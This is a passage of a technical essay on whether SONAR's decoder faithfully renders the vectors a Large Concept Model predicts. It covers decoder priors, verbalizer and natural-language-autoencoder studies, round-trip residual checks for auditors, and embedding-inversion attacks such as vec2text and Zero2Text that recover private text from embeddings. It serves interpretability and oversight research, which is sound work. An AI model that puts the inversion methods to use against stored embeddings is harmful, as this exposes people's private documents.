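Decoding the vector again would not help, because SONAR's standard procedure has no randomness. It uses beam search, which keeps several likely partial sentences as it goes and outputs the most probable result. The decoder would therefore write A every time, not 83% of the time. *SPARTA* (2025), which generates paraphrases with SONAR, keeps the default of five candidates. B might well be among the five, so printing the runner-up with its probability would be more informative.

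The vector of a real sentence usually fits that sentence far more than 20 times as well as it fits a competing sentence. Otherwise, encoding a sentence and decoding it again would fail much more often. The decoder's prior has more influence when a predicted vector is slightly wrong or when the two competing sentences have similar vectors.

By the same arithmetic, the decoder writes B only if the evidence from the vector favors it by more than 99 to 1. An unexpected word in a readout is therefore strong evidence about the vector, but the decoder may write an expected word with little support from it. If the truck is on the river in the transcript, the vector probably encoded that too. The same inference doesn't work for an invoice number, because the decoder gives no digit a much higher probability than the others, and a small error in the vector can change the number.

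### Editing a single word

One participant in an AI safety training course tried to change individual words by editing SONAR vectors. The participant encoded two strings that differed in one word, subtracted one vector from the other, and added the difference to the vector of a third string. The strings were mostly filler tokens.

Adding the vector of "_ _ _ cat _" and subtracting that of "_ _ _ dog _" turned "dog a bit dog b" into "cat a bit cat b". Using "dog _ _ cat _" and "dog _ _ dog _" instead replaced only the second "dog". The vectors therefore hold some information about a word's position, as well as which word it is.

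The participant then tried to replace "bit" with "apple", which should have produced the ungrammatical "dog a apple dog b". The decoder instead wrote "dog a likes dog b", filling the verb's place with a word that appeared in neither the original nor the edit. The participant concluded that the decoder tends to write valid language even from a corrupted vector, though the meaning may change.

A strong prior would produce this result, but the edit may also have failed to produce the intended vector. Adding a difference taken from filler strings to the embedding of a more sentence-like string could give a vector that really is closer to "dog a likes dog b" than to the intended nonsense. Encoding both strings and measuring their distances from the edited vector would help distinguish these explanations.

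The decoder can also write ungrammatical text. In the same project, it reproduced short strings such as "_ dog _ _ _ _" perfectly, but beyond about 30 tokens it sometimes put "dog" in the wrong position or wrote only filler. This fits the Bayesian account, because after a long run of filler the most likely next token is more filler, and a vector that encodes the position of "dog" only vaguely can't overcome that.

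These experiments lasted days and used a handful of strings, with no count of how often an edit failed. They show that the decoder can return a fluent sentence other than the intended one, but they don't measure how often this happens with an LCM's predictions.

### A cost estimate with a little noise

Kersting and colleagues tested smaller errors than the fragility study did. They took a sentence about the cost of a proposed US regulation, added random noise with a length of about 0.032 to its SONAR vector, and decoded the result, repeating this ten times with different noise. An LCM's errors can easily be larger than this. On ROC-stories, for example, Base-LCM's average round-trip residual was at least 0.060.

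The original sentence estimated the cost at $29 million, with a range of $7.7 million to $87 million. All ten decoded versions left out the range, though they kept the $29 million and both discount rates, and most of the prose barely changed.

| Range in the decoded sentence | Times |
|---|---|
| $7.7 million to $8.7 million | 4 |
| $77 million to $87 million | 3 |
| $77 million to $8.7 million | 1 |
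| $7,700 to $8,700 | 1 |
| Two figures that no longer form a range | 1 |

The pattern looks more like the effect of a learned prior than of random digit errors. The top of the original range is 11 times the bottom, which is unusual. In eight of the ten versions, the top is only 13% above the bottom, as we would expect if the decoder had learned that the two ends of a range are usually similar in size. This is only a conjecture, because Kersting and colleagues don't show what the decoder writes without noise. The sentence is also nearly 300 characters long, well over the 200-character limit in Meta's pipeline.

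In those same eight versions, the estimate of $29 million falls outside its own range. Checking whether the figures in a sentence agree can therefore reveal an error that is easy to miss in fluent wording.

### What fluency can show

The decoder looks for a likely sequence of words, so fluent text doesn't show that the vector encodes a sentence or that the details came from the vector. Kersting and colleagues decoded the midpoint between the embeddings of "I like to run in the park" and "I like to walk in the library". The result was "I like to walk in the park", which gives no sign that it came from an average.

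Strange text is more informative. In another test, the same researchers took the midpoint between the embeddings of two long sentences, one about a well-planned journey and one about a failed expedition. They then moved away from it in a random direction, by half the distance between the two embeddings. The decoded text was grammatical but made no sense, describing preparation that "was not aware of any substantial obstacle arrangements". A reader who saw this in a transcript would have good reason to suspect that something was wrong with the vector.

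Checking the decoded text for odd sentences will therefore catch some invalid vectors but miss those that decode to something short and sensible. The LCM's low fluency score on news summaries suggests that its decoder doesn't make every output fluent, although that score was a poor measure even of human writing.

A classifier applied directly to the vector might detect information that is hidden in the decoded text. Another informal project on SONAR used its vectors to classify texts as grammatical or not with 93% accuracy, and additions as correct or not with 76% accuracy. If such a classifier labeled a vector ungrammatical but the decoder produced a grammatical sentence, the decoder probably corrected an error. But a classifier trained on vectors of real text could be unreliable on vectors predicted by a Large Concept Model.

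### The dilemma of a noise-tolerant decoder

An LCM's predictions are never exact, so its decoder has to recover the intended sentence from an imperfect vector. Janeiro and colleagues say that models of this kind "depend on robust text decoders". Their own decoder is robust enough to translate speech, although it was trained only on text vectors. The speech vectors come from an encoder trained to match the text encoder's output.

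A tolerant decoder has to write the same sentence for many different vectors. When Kersting and colleagues moved an embedding a quarter of the way from a sentence about running in the park to one about walking in the library, the decoded sentence didn't change. When they moved a quarter of the way from a negative restaurant review to a positive one, the food was still terrible and the service slow in the decoded text. Halfway, the food was excellent but the service was still slow.

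Bayes' rule shows how tolerance strengthens the prior. Suppose the decoder expects random noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the vectors of A and B are a distance D apart. For a vector that lies a fraction t of the way from A to B, the evidence favors B by

exp( D²(2t − 1) / 2σ² ) to 1

If the prior favors A by 99 to 1, the decoder switches from A to B at

t = ½ + (σ² / D²) × ln 99

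When σ is a sixth of D, the decoder switches from A to B at t ≈ 0.63, so it writes A for somewhat more than half of the line between them. Doubling σ, the assumed noise, to a third of D moves the switch to t ≈ 1.01, just beyond B, so the decoder writes A even when it receives the exact vector of B.

Real noise training is less severe than this. The decoder that Meta trained on noisy vectors was better than the original at reproducing sentences from clean vectors, which couldn't have happened if it had often replaced sentences with likelier alternatives. But Meta's test sentences came from ordinary web pages, books and news, where the likelier wording is usually the right one. A better test would use pairs of sentences, one ordinary and one deliberately odd, that differ in one word. If the decoder turned odd sentences into ordinary ones much more often than the reverse, the prior would be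 the likely cause, though researchers would still have to check that the encoder had kept the odd word.

The designer of an LCM therefore has to choose how much noise the decoder should tolerate. A decoder designed for little noise will turn small prediction errors into wrong or garbled words. If it is designed for a lot of noise, it will correct those errors, but it will also correct strange ideas that the LCM really did represent, which an auditor looking for faulty reasoning would most want to see.

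One defense of tolerant decoders is that small deviations in a vector may carry no content. If the LCM would continue the same way without the deviation, the corrected sentence is a better report than a garbled one. Some deviations do seem harmless. For example, the vectors of an English sentence and its Spanish translation differ slightly but decode to the same text.

This reply may be right about many deviations, but whether it is depends on the model that reads the vectors, so experiments on the decoder alone can't establish it. In the video experiment described earlier, the LCM wrote better summaries from vectors whose extra content the captions had lost, which is a counterexample to the general claim. Designers could at least keep a strict decoder alongside the tolerant one and flag sentences where the two decoders disagree. They could also have the decoder re-encode its draft and revise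 it to fit the vector more closely.

### Training the decoder along with the model

The decoder can also leave out details that the vector holds. Numbers may be an example, since exact retrieval of them rose from 21.6% to 41% when Dragunov and colleagues trained SONAR's decoder along with SONAR-LLM.

Before fine-tuning the models to retrieve numbers, the researchers trained them on textbooks, encyclopedia articles and news. At that stage, letting the decoder learn cut the prediction loss on unseen text by more than 10%. But a decoder can reduce this loss just by learning which words are common in this kind of text, so the drop is weak evidence that it was extracting more information from the vectors.

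The improvement in retrieving numbers is more striking, but the experiment compares two complete systems, so it can't separate two possible explanations. The improvement may be partly because the original predicted vectors already held the missing numbers and the frozen decoder failed to write them. Or the model and the decoder may have developed a new code together, in which case the old vectors may never have held the numbers.

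The result is more informative about the vectors of the input sentences, which came from SONAR's encoder. Only the decoder had been unfrozen. A model can't reliably guess an arbitrary number, so in roughly 41% of cases the encoded input must have held enough information to recover the number exactly. The true share could be higher, because in the other cases the model may have failed to find the right sentence or pass the number on.

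To find out what the original predicted vectors contained, researchers could take the model trained with the frozen decoder, keep its predictions unchanged, and train only a new decoder on them. If accuracy on unseen examples then rose to 41%, the original vectors must already have contained the numbers. Duquenne and colleagues made a similar comparison earlier by retraining only SONAR's decoder, but they used real sentences. Their comparison is cleaner, although BLEU, unlike exact-number accuracy, gives some credit for well-informed guesses.

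### Tools that describe activations in words

Tools that describe what happens inside ordinary language models have the same problem. One such tool, a verbalizer, is a language model that receives activations, the vectors a target model computes as it processes text, and describes them in words. Its description may come from the activations or from what the verbalizer already knows.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested two such methods in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* Patchscopes inserts an activation into a language model that has had no further training, while LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations. They asked simple factual questions, such as which currency a country uses. As a control, they gave the same questions to a model that saw the target model's input text but none of its activations.

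With Llama-3.1-8B, the control and LIT each answered 64% of the questions correctly on average, and Patchscopes answered 38%. With Ministral-8B, the control scored 68%, LIT 61% and Patchscopes 27%. A good score on these questions therefore doesn't show that a verbalizer has extracted anything from the activations beyond what is in the input text.

For a stricter test, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of invented people. In the first version, the facts fitted common associations with each person's name, and LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers trained a model on the same facts shuffled among the people, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original associations better than the facts the model had learned.

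In a third version, the countries, foods and games were invented too. Both methods scored zero on every question, although the target model had learned the answers. This doesn't prove that the methods ignored the activations, because the facts may have been hard to find in them. On a larger version of the dataset with at most ten possible answers per question, a simple classifier trained on the activations reached only 18–38% accuracy.

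The reverse test is stronger evidence against the verbalizers. Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the verbalizer but not to the target, so a faithful description should have contained none of them. LIT gave the invented answers 12–45% of the time, depending on the question, and Patchscopes 24–50%. Some of these were probably lucky guesses, but even those used an invented fact that the target had not been taught.

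### Natural Language Autoencoders

Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders (NLAs) are closer to SONAR's design because they turn a vector into text and back. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a verbalizer to describe an activation and a second model, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from the description. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that a description counts as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The round-trip residual is based on the same idea.

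The trained NLAs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations of three Claude models, and their descriptions helped explain some unusual behavior. But the descriptions also contained false statements about the model's input text. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* quotes figures for Claude Opus 4.6 showing that 64% of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28% of claims about named people or things and 24% of claims about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, even as reconstruction improved. Deleting a true claim from a description generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims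 that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested whether accurate reconstruction requires accurate text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) normally begins training with descriptions written by Claude. The researchers built one NLA for Qwen2.5-7B this way, and another that started from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false.

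| Starting descriptions | Variation recovered | Claims judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 68% | 0.7% |

The NLA that started from false descriptions reconstructed the activations almost as well as the ordinary NLA, although hardly anything it wrote was true. One reason may be that Claude usually quoted the last words of the text correctly even when told to invent the rest, and much of the reconstruction depends on those words. An NLA that learned only from the final paragraph of each description, which concerns the last token, recovered 67%. The false statements may also have been related to the real text in a regular way that the reconstructor could learn. The experiment used only a small model, whose ordinary NLA was much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6.

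### How much applies to SONAR

The results about details are the most relevant to SONAR. A verbalizer's themes are more reliable than its specifics, and the noisy cost estimate likewise kept its subject but had the wrong range. In both cases, a vague or noisy vector can determine the topic while the decoder fills in the details.

An NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor learn together, so training could produce a code in which false sentences stand for the right activations. This is the most serious failure of the NLAs, but it should be less of a problem for SONAR, whose encoder learned from human-written sentences and their translations and stays fixed while the LCM trains. The encoder gives "The truck is late" a vector suited to that meaning, whatever the decoder does. A small round-trip residual is therefore better evidence that a sentence decoded by SONAR is accurate than good reconstruction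 is for an NLA's explanation, though a false detail can still add very little to the residual.

Li and colleagues' findings about knowledge that the verbalizer itself adds depend more on which verbalizer is used. Theirs were general-purpose language models answering questions about particular people, and a model asked a question tends to give a plausible answer. SONAR's decoder receives only a vector and the name of the output language. It probably has fewer facts to add, because it learned mainly to translate.

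The decoder also decodes each vector separately, without seeing the rest of the document. It can't adjust the dispatcher's fourth sentence to agree with the third, so if the sentences of a transcript fit together, that coherence comes mostly from the LCM. The decoder's prior can still make each sentence look more ordinary than what its vector encodes, and a series of ordinary sentences may look like better reasoning than the model did.

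A decoder that has learned more facts, such as the Llama-based one in Omnilingual SONAR, would increase the risk. Suppose an LCM using that space predicts a vector close to that of "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The decoder might write "Canberra" instead, and the transcript would hide the LCM's factual error. Training the decoder on exact translation works against this, because an exact translation preserves false statements. Encoding and decoding sentences with deliberate factual errors would show how often the decoder corrects them.

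Li and colleagues' control, which removes the activations and keeps everything else, also suggests a way to measure directly what a SONAR vector contributes to the decoder's choice of words. An auditor could make the decoder begin with "The driver parked the truck" and record the odds it gives to "on" against "by", first with the LCM's vector and then averaged over the vectors of many unrelated sentences. In the example at the start, the odds of "on" would be about 1 to 5 with the LCM's vector and 1 to 99 without it. Dividing the first by the second gives the vector's contribution, about 20 to 1 in favor of "on", even though the decoder writes "by". The unrelated vectors would give only an approximate prior, because the decoder never learned to continue a sentence that contradicts its vector.

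## What research on inverting text embeddings shows

SONAR's decoder converts each vector into a sentence once, without checking the sentence against the vector. Privacy researchers study the closely related problem of recovering text from embeddings. Their best-known method makes many attempts, re-encoding each one to measure how close it is to the original embedding.

Embedding inversion is the recovery of a text from its embedding, usually with a model trained for the purpose. Many organisations keep embeddings of their documents in search databases run by another company, which receives the vectors without the text. If an attacker can turn the vectors back into text, a leak of the vectors also exposes the documents. The attacker usually needs to run the encoder on texts of their own choosing, which any customer of a commercial embedding service can do.

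### Guess, re-encode, correct

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, introduced a method called vec2text. They treat inversion as a search for the text x whose embedding has the greatest cosine similarity to the target vector e:

x̂ = the text x that maximizes cos(encode(x), e)

Trying every possible text is infeasible, so vec2text uses trained models to guess the text and then improve the guess. A language model with about 235 million parameters generates a first guess from e. The program encodes that guess and subtracts the resulting vector from e. A second model, the corrector, takes e, the guess's vector, the difference between them and the guess's text, and generates a new version. The program encodes the new version, and the cycle repeats up to 50 times.

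Morris and colleagues give an example about Nabo Gass, a German glass artist. These are the details in each attempt to recover the text, with the similarity between the attempt's embedding and the target embedding.

| Attempt | Date of birth | Place of birth | Occupation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
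| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The fourth attempt is exactly right. The third lacks only a comma, while the second has the wrong day and the wrong town. The second and third still have the same similarity to the target, to two decimal places.

Beam search makes the method more thorough by keeping several candidate texts at each round, say eight. The corrector generates eight new versions of each, and the program encodes up to 64 results and keeps the eight closest to the target vector. This search ranks complete texts by how well they match the vector, unlike the beam search in SONAR's decoder, which uses probability.

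### The 2023 results

Morris and colleagues tested two encoders, neither of which came with a decoder. GTR-base is a search model that produces 768 numbers per text, and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 produces 1,536. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, with BLEU in brackets.

| Method | GTR-base, 32 tokens | ada-002, about 32 tokens | ada-002, about 81 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
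| First guess | 0% (31.9) | 0% (26.2) | 0.6% (17.0) |
| 1 correction | 0% (50.7) | 5.2% (44.1) | 1.4% (29.9) |
| 50 corrections | 40.6% (85.4) | 14.8% (62.3) | 3.4% (44.4) |
| 50 corrections with beam search | 92.0% (97.3) | 60.9% (83.4) | 8.0% (55.0) |

Every row in a column of the table starts from the same kind of vector, so the vector already contained the information that the first guess missed. Generating more first guesses and keeping the closest one raised exact recovery from GTR-base only from 0% to 1%. The gain came from feeding the difference between the target vector and the guess's vector back into the corrector. In a separate comparison, a corrector with that feedback recovered 52.0% of texts after 50 rounds, versus 4.2% for one trained to revise without it.

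The first guess mattered little. When Morris and colleagues replaced it with random tokens, 20 rounds of correction recovered 50.0% of the texts exactly, compared with 51.6% from the usual first guess. If the method relied mostly on plausible wording, starting from random tokens should have hurt it more.

Results on hospital notes are further evidence that the details come from the vector. Invented names had replaced the patients' real ones in these notes, so a language model could not have known them. The first guess recovered 10.8% of full names, and the corrected text recovered 89.2%. Only 26% of the notes were recovered exactly, and specialist terms were recovered less accurately than common medical words.

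Limited embedding capacity doesn't explain the failures on longer texts. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries at most 15 bits, so 81 tokens carry at most 1,215 bits, less than one bit for each of ada-002's 1,536 numbers. Either the encoder discards some of the text or the corrector fails to recover it, and the experiment doesn't show which.

### What later studies could reproduce

Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, reran the released vec2text models on 1,000 texts per test. They recovered 94.0% of the 32-token texts from GTR-base and 8.1% of the 81-token texts from ada-002, reproducing the best and worst of the main results.

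They couldn't reproduce the 60.9% recovery rate for 32-token texts embedded with ada-002, because the inverter trained for that length was never released. The released inverter, trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, recovered only 4.8% of them. Both inverters they tested worked best on texts of the length they had been trained for. An inverter may therefore fail on a short text because it was trained for a different length, so its failure is poor evidence that the embedding doesn't encode the words.

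Seputis and colleagues also tested inversion on passwords from a leaked collection. The ada-002 inverter recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, although it was trained on ordinary web prose. The GTR-base inverter recovered none. The medium group includes strings such as "huevos1998", which a decoder is unlikely to produce unless the vector carries information about them. The ada-002 result is therefore mildly encouraging for invoice numbers and other arbitrary strings, but the inverter still failed to recover most of the passwords.

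Small changes to the vectors made the recovered text much less accurate. Seputis and colleagues stored each coordinate in 8 bits, which by their formula should change it by at most about 0.4% of the largest coordinate. On one collection of arguments, BLEU fell from 59.1 to 19.0, while search quality stayed the same. Morris and colleagues earlier added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every coordinate, and BLEU fell to 13% of its original value. For a GTR-base vector of length 1, the added noise has a length of about 0.28. Both teams used inverters trained on exact embeddings, and both point out that an attacker could train one on altered vectors instead.

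In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) extended the method to two newer commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed. They trained new inverters for both and for GTR-base, then tested each inverter on five categories of text, with 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each category. They allowed at most five corrections, without beam search over whole texts, and ignored differences in capitalization and spacing.

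| Text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The drop for GTR-base, from 92% in 2023 to 15% at best, doesn't mean the earlier result was wrong, because Elaasar and Lopes used a tenth of the corrections and different texts. They also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens and tested on texts that probably had fewer than 20, a mismatch that Seputis and colleagues had found harmful. The new figures come from a modest attack, so a stronger one might recover more.

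Health questions may have scored highest because many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of…", which a language model can complete from very little information. Elaasar and Lopes say they can't separate the vector's contribution from that of the decoder prior. They didn't run a control with the vectors shuffled among the texts, which would have shown how many words the inverter could get right without the correct vector.

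Newer attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which learns a linear map from the target encoder's space to the attacker's own and uses a text generator already trained on the attacker's space. It also describes Zero2Text, which uses a general language model to propose sentences instead of training an inverter. Zero2Text scores the sentences against the target vector and updates its map between the two spaces as it goes. All the attacks the paper surveys still require either access to the encoder or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Someone checking an LCM already has access to the encoder, because Meta has released SONAR.

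### What carries over to SONAR

These experiments make it very likely that a SONAR vector can hold nearly all of a short sentence. GTR-base has fewer coordinates than SONAR, and its training for search involved no decoder that had to reproduce the wording. Meta's limit of 200 characters per piece is roughly 50 English tokens, which is between the lengths at which vec2text did very well and very badly. Omnilingual SONAR's near-perfect reconstruction of documents, described earlier, suggests that vectors can also preserve the longer pieces when the encoder and decoder suit the task.

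They also show that a single pass through a decoder can miss content that a search would recover. It is less clear how much SONAR's decoder misses, because its output is much closer to the original text than vec2text's first guess. *The Semantic Bottleneck* (Landau, Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) compared encoders by embedding sentences and turning them back into text. SONAR scored 0.981 on the paper's measure of reconstruction, and ada-002 with a vec2text inverter scored 0.888. Correction therefore has less room to improve SONAR's output, but the remaining errors include wrong figures and reversed roles, which matter most in a record of reasoning.

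A corrector for SONAR would be straightforward to train. It would take as input the decoder's sentence, that sentence's encoding and the original vector. A participant in an online discussion of SONAR guessed that such a loop would give more accurate reconstructions, which seems right for the vectors of real sentences.

### A predicted vector has no original

In every experiment so far, the researchers encoded a text and checked whether the inverter could return it without seeing it. An LCM's predicted vector wasn't encoded from a text, so there is no original to compare the decoded sentence with. The true next sentence in the document can't substitute for one, because a model may reasonably predict something else.

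In the same online discussion, a participant took the SONAR vector of "A king is a male monarch", added that of "A bachelorette is an unmarried woman" and subtracted that of "A bachelor is an unmarried man". The decoder produced "A kingwoman is a male monarch". The participant presumably hoped for "A queen is a female monarch". We could encode both sentences and measure which is closer to the combined vector, but neither is its source text, because the vector was calculated from three others rather than encoded from a single sentence.

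High recovery rates show that the embeddings of different texts usually differ enough for a search to tell them apart. They don't show how to interpret a point between those embeddings, where two sentences may fit about equally well or no sentence may fit at all. In the setting Morris and colleagues study, an attacker who reaches a similarity of exactly 1 has almost certainly found the original text. A search on a predicted vector will hardly ever reach 1, so it lacks that signal to stop.

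Landau and colleagues inverted predicted embeddings in a case where the original text was known. They recorded the magnetic fields of one person's brain during more than 62 hours of Sherlock Holmes audiobooks. A model predicted each sentence's ada-002 embedding from the recording, and a vec2text inverter turned the prediction into text. The resulting text scored 0.830 on BERTScore, which compares texts by the similarity of their words in context, compared with 0.819 for a control that used noise.

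The inverter produced text even when the vector held almost nothing about the sentence, and only comparison with the audiobook and the control showed how little of the sentence it had recovered. An LCM's predictions should do much better, because brain recordings are far noisier than an LCM's context. But a person reading an LCM's transcript has no original like the audiobook to check it against. The control also suggests that the high BERTScores of Elaasar and Lopes are less impressive than they look. They report more than 87 out of 100 for all prose, and noise reached 82 here, although the two tests used different texts.

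### Re-encoding as a check on the readout

Comparing a text with its vector doesn't require an original, so this part of vec2text still works on a predicted vector. For a predicted vector x̂ and any candidate sentence s, define

r(s) = ‖encode(s) − x̂‖

When s is the sentence that the decoder wrote, r(s) is the round-trip residual. Calculating r(s) for other sentences as well shows whether the decoder chose the best available description. A fuller check could work like this:

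1. Collect several candidates. Take all five sentences from SONAR's beam search and the output of a second decoder. Then write rivals to the leading candidate by changing its numbers, removing or adding "not", and swapping who did what.
2. Encode every candidate with the original, frozen SONAR encoder and calculate r(s).
3. Try to improve the closest few, either with a corrector trained on slightly noisy SONAR vectors or with a general language model that proposes edits, much as Zero2Text does. Keep an edit only if it lowers r(s), and stop after a fixed number of rounds.
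4. Compare the results with a threshold, and print every candidate that passes, including those that contradict the leading one.

If correction lowers the residual sharply, the decoder's first sentence probably left out or changed something that the vector encoded. If the residual stays high through many rounds, there may be no sentence whose embedding is close to the vector, though a weak search could produce the same result.

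The search can also return a misleading text whose embedding closely matches the target. Morris and colleagues cite earlier work that constructed pairs of texts with similar embeddings and no words in common. They found no sign of this problem in their own results, but their targets were the embeddings of real texts. For a vector that encodes no sentence, a long search may settle on a strange string that fits slightly better than any sensible sentence. Printing the decoder's probability for each candidate beside its residual would help readers notice this.

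### Setting the threshold

A residual of 0.05 means little until we know what size is normal. *SelfLift* (2026) shows how to find out by measuring how much vectors that represent images change when decoded into an image and encoded again. On 1,000 calibration samples, the average change was 0.019 for vectors from real high-resolution images and 0.359 for vectors made by directly enlarging low-resolution ones. Almost any threshold between those averages would separate the two groups.

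For SONAR, an auditor could run the procedure on the vectors of several thousand real sentences and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of their residuals. These vectors must go through the same number of correction rounds as the LCM's, because more searching lowers every residual. Long sentences and sentences full of numbers probably need their own thresholds. Even then, one ordinary sentence in 20 would fail, so a sound transcript of 20 sentences would have a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95²⁰).

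Calibrating on real sentences also makes the standard too strict in one respect. When the decoder copies a sentence exactly, the residual is zero, which an LCM's inexact predictions can't match. A useful second calibration would be for the auditor to disturb the vectors of known sentences by various amounts and record how often the closest candidate still has the original meaning. This would give an estimated error rate for each size of residual instead of a pass or fail. The disturbances should include blends of two plausible continuations as well as random noise, because an LCM's errors are more likely to be blends.

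### How two contradictory sentences can both pass

Suppose the dispatcher's LCM predicts a vector and the auditor has two candidate sentences. Sentence A is "The truck will reach the bridge at seven" and sentence B is "The truck will reach the bridge at five". The bridge closes at six, so the two sentences lead to opposite decisions. The threshold is 0.060.

Any three points lie in a plane, so two coordinates are enough to describe them. With invented positions for all three:

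A = (0, 0), B = (0.07, 0), x̂ = (0.03, 0.04)

r(A) = √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.050

r(B) = √(0.04² + 0.04²) ≈ 0.057

Both sentences pass. An auditor who tested only the decoder's output, A, would have approved it without learning that B fits almost as well.

The check still rules out many sentences. By the triangle inequality, any sentence whose embedding is more than 0.110 from A's must be more than 0.060 from the predicted vector, so it fails the check. The video captions discussed earlier were typically about 0.31 apart, which suggests that most unrelated sentences would be excluded. A small residual is therefore good evidence about the subject of a vector, but weak evidence about details such as an hour or a "not".

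Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. To guarantee that A and B never both pass, the threshold would have to be below 0.035, half the distance between them. At that level both fail, so the auditor has no reading.

The direction of the error is more informative than its size. If x̂ were the embedding of A plus random noise of length 0.05, spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, the noise would typically move it only about 0.05/√1024 ≈ 0.0016 along the line toward B. Here the vector has moved 0.03 along that line, 19 times as far. Real errors may be confined to fewer dimensions. Landau and colleagues estimate that SONAR's embeddings effectively occupy about 197, which would raise the typical figure to 0.0036, still far below 0.03. The vector is therefore probably a blend of A and B, not a noisy version of either. This test works only for rivals that someone has written down, which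 is a good reason to generate them systematically.

The problem with the second and third attempts at Nabo Gass's biography also arises with real SONAR vectors. In Kersting and colleagues' example about funding, the negated sentence was closer to the original than a mild rewording was, so any cosine threshold loose enough to accept the rewording also accepts the negation.

### What a small residual leaves open

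Researchers outside text generation have reached similar conclusions about round-trip checks. *Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) runs a diffusion model's predictions forward in time and then backward, and treats them as reliable only as far as they return close to the starting data. It calls this check "necessary, not sufficient", because errors in the two directions can cancel.

*What Makes a Latent Space Shared?* (2026) gives a mathematical example from the modelling of movement. Two systems encode data by shuffling its coordinates in different ways, and each decodes by undoing its own shuffle. Both systems pass their own round-trip tests, and their vectors have the same overall distribution. But if one system decodes a vector from the other, the coordinates come out in the wrong places.

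SONAR has some protection against this because the LCM learned from vectors that SONAR's encoder produced. But the residual compares SONAR's decoder only with SONAR's encoder. The test does not involve the LCM, which could respond strongly to a small difference that the encoder and decoder both treat as unimportant.

### The missing measurement

No published study appears to have run this procedure on an LCM's predictions or even reported their plain round-trip residual. The nearest result comes from Cosmos, the text-diffusion system mentioned earlier. In *Compressed and Smooth Latent Space for Text Diffusion Modeling*, Meshchaninov, Chimbulatov and colleagues (2025) generated vectors, decoded them into text, encoded the text and measured the mean squared difference from the original vectors. Cosmos represents a text of up to 128 tokens with 16 vectors, so its figures don't transfer directly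 to SONAR.

The difference was 0.721 with a basic autoencoder, trained only to reproduce text, and 0.499 after three changes to the training meant to make the space more tolerant of errors. The researchers scale every coordinate to a variance of 1. If they measured the difference on the scaled vectors, it would be about 2 for two unrelated texts. Even the better system's vectors would then be about half as far from their own decoded text as unrelated texts are from each other (√(0.499/2) ≈ 0.50).

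Meshchaninov and colleagues don't report a matching figure for real texts, which is needed for calibration. Their basic autoencoder could reproduce real text perfectly in another test, so its residual on real text should have been close to zero. A system can evidently reconstruct real sentences very well and still have a large residual on generated vectors, so SONAR's good scores on real text can't replace measuring the residual on vectors that an LCM generates.

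## Whether later steps use what the decoded text says

Checks on the encoder and decoder can't show how the next step uses a vector. Because Meta's LCM uses continuous inference, testing this requires changing a vector and comparing what the model generates next.

### A distinction the text doesn't show

The course participant who edited single words in SONAR vectors also compared about 300 English sentences with their Spanish translations. The vectors of a sentence and its translation were always closer together than those of two unrelated sentences, but they weren't identical. The difference from the English vector to the Spanish one had nearly the same direction and length for every pair. Adding the average difference to an English sentence's vector made it practically identical to the Spanish one and didn't change the decoded text.

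The vectors therefore held a distinction that the decoded text did not show. We would expect this because SONAR's translation training teaches the decoder to write the same sentence whichever language the vector came from. The participant suggested that the encoder might keep the source language because it could help a decoder translate. For example, "I'm a bit blue" describes sadness in English, but a literal Spanish version describes a colour.

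This was a quick experiment on one pair of languages, with short sentences that a language model had written. It also involved no LCM, so it doesn't show whether a later step would use the difference.

Barrault and colleagues state that the LCM has no information on the input language. If the Spanish result is general, that isn't quite right, because a model could work out the language from the vector. An LCM trained on documents in many languages might learn that Spanish ones mention Madrid more often than Leeds. If it then placed the dispatcher's truck in Spain because the input was in Spanish, a person reading its transcript in English would have no way to see why.

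Meta trained its 7-billion-parameter LCM only on English, so it couldn't have learned such associations. It still summarized news in 42 languages, with a ROUGE-L score of 23.5 in English and 30.4 in Vietnamese, although scores in different languages aren't strictly comparable. Vectors from another language evidently don't stop the model from working, but they might affect its output.

### The same task with and without text between steps

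Hwang and colleagues provide the best available comparison of continuous and re-encoded inference. Their GPT-2 model takes the question as ordinary tokens, then predicts one vector per reasoning step.

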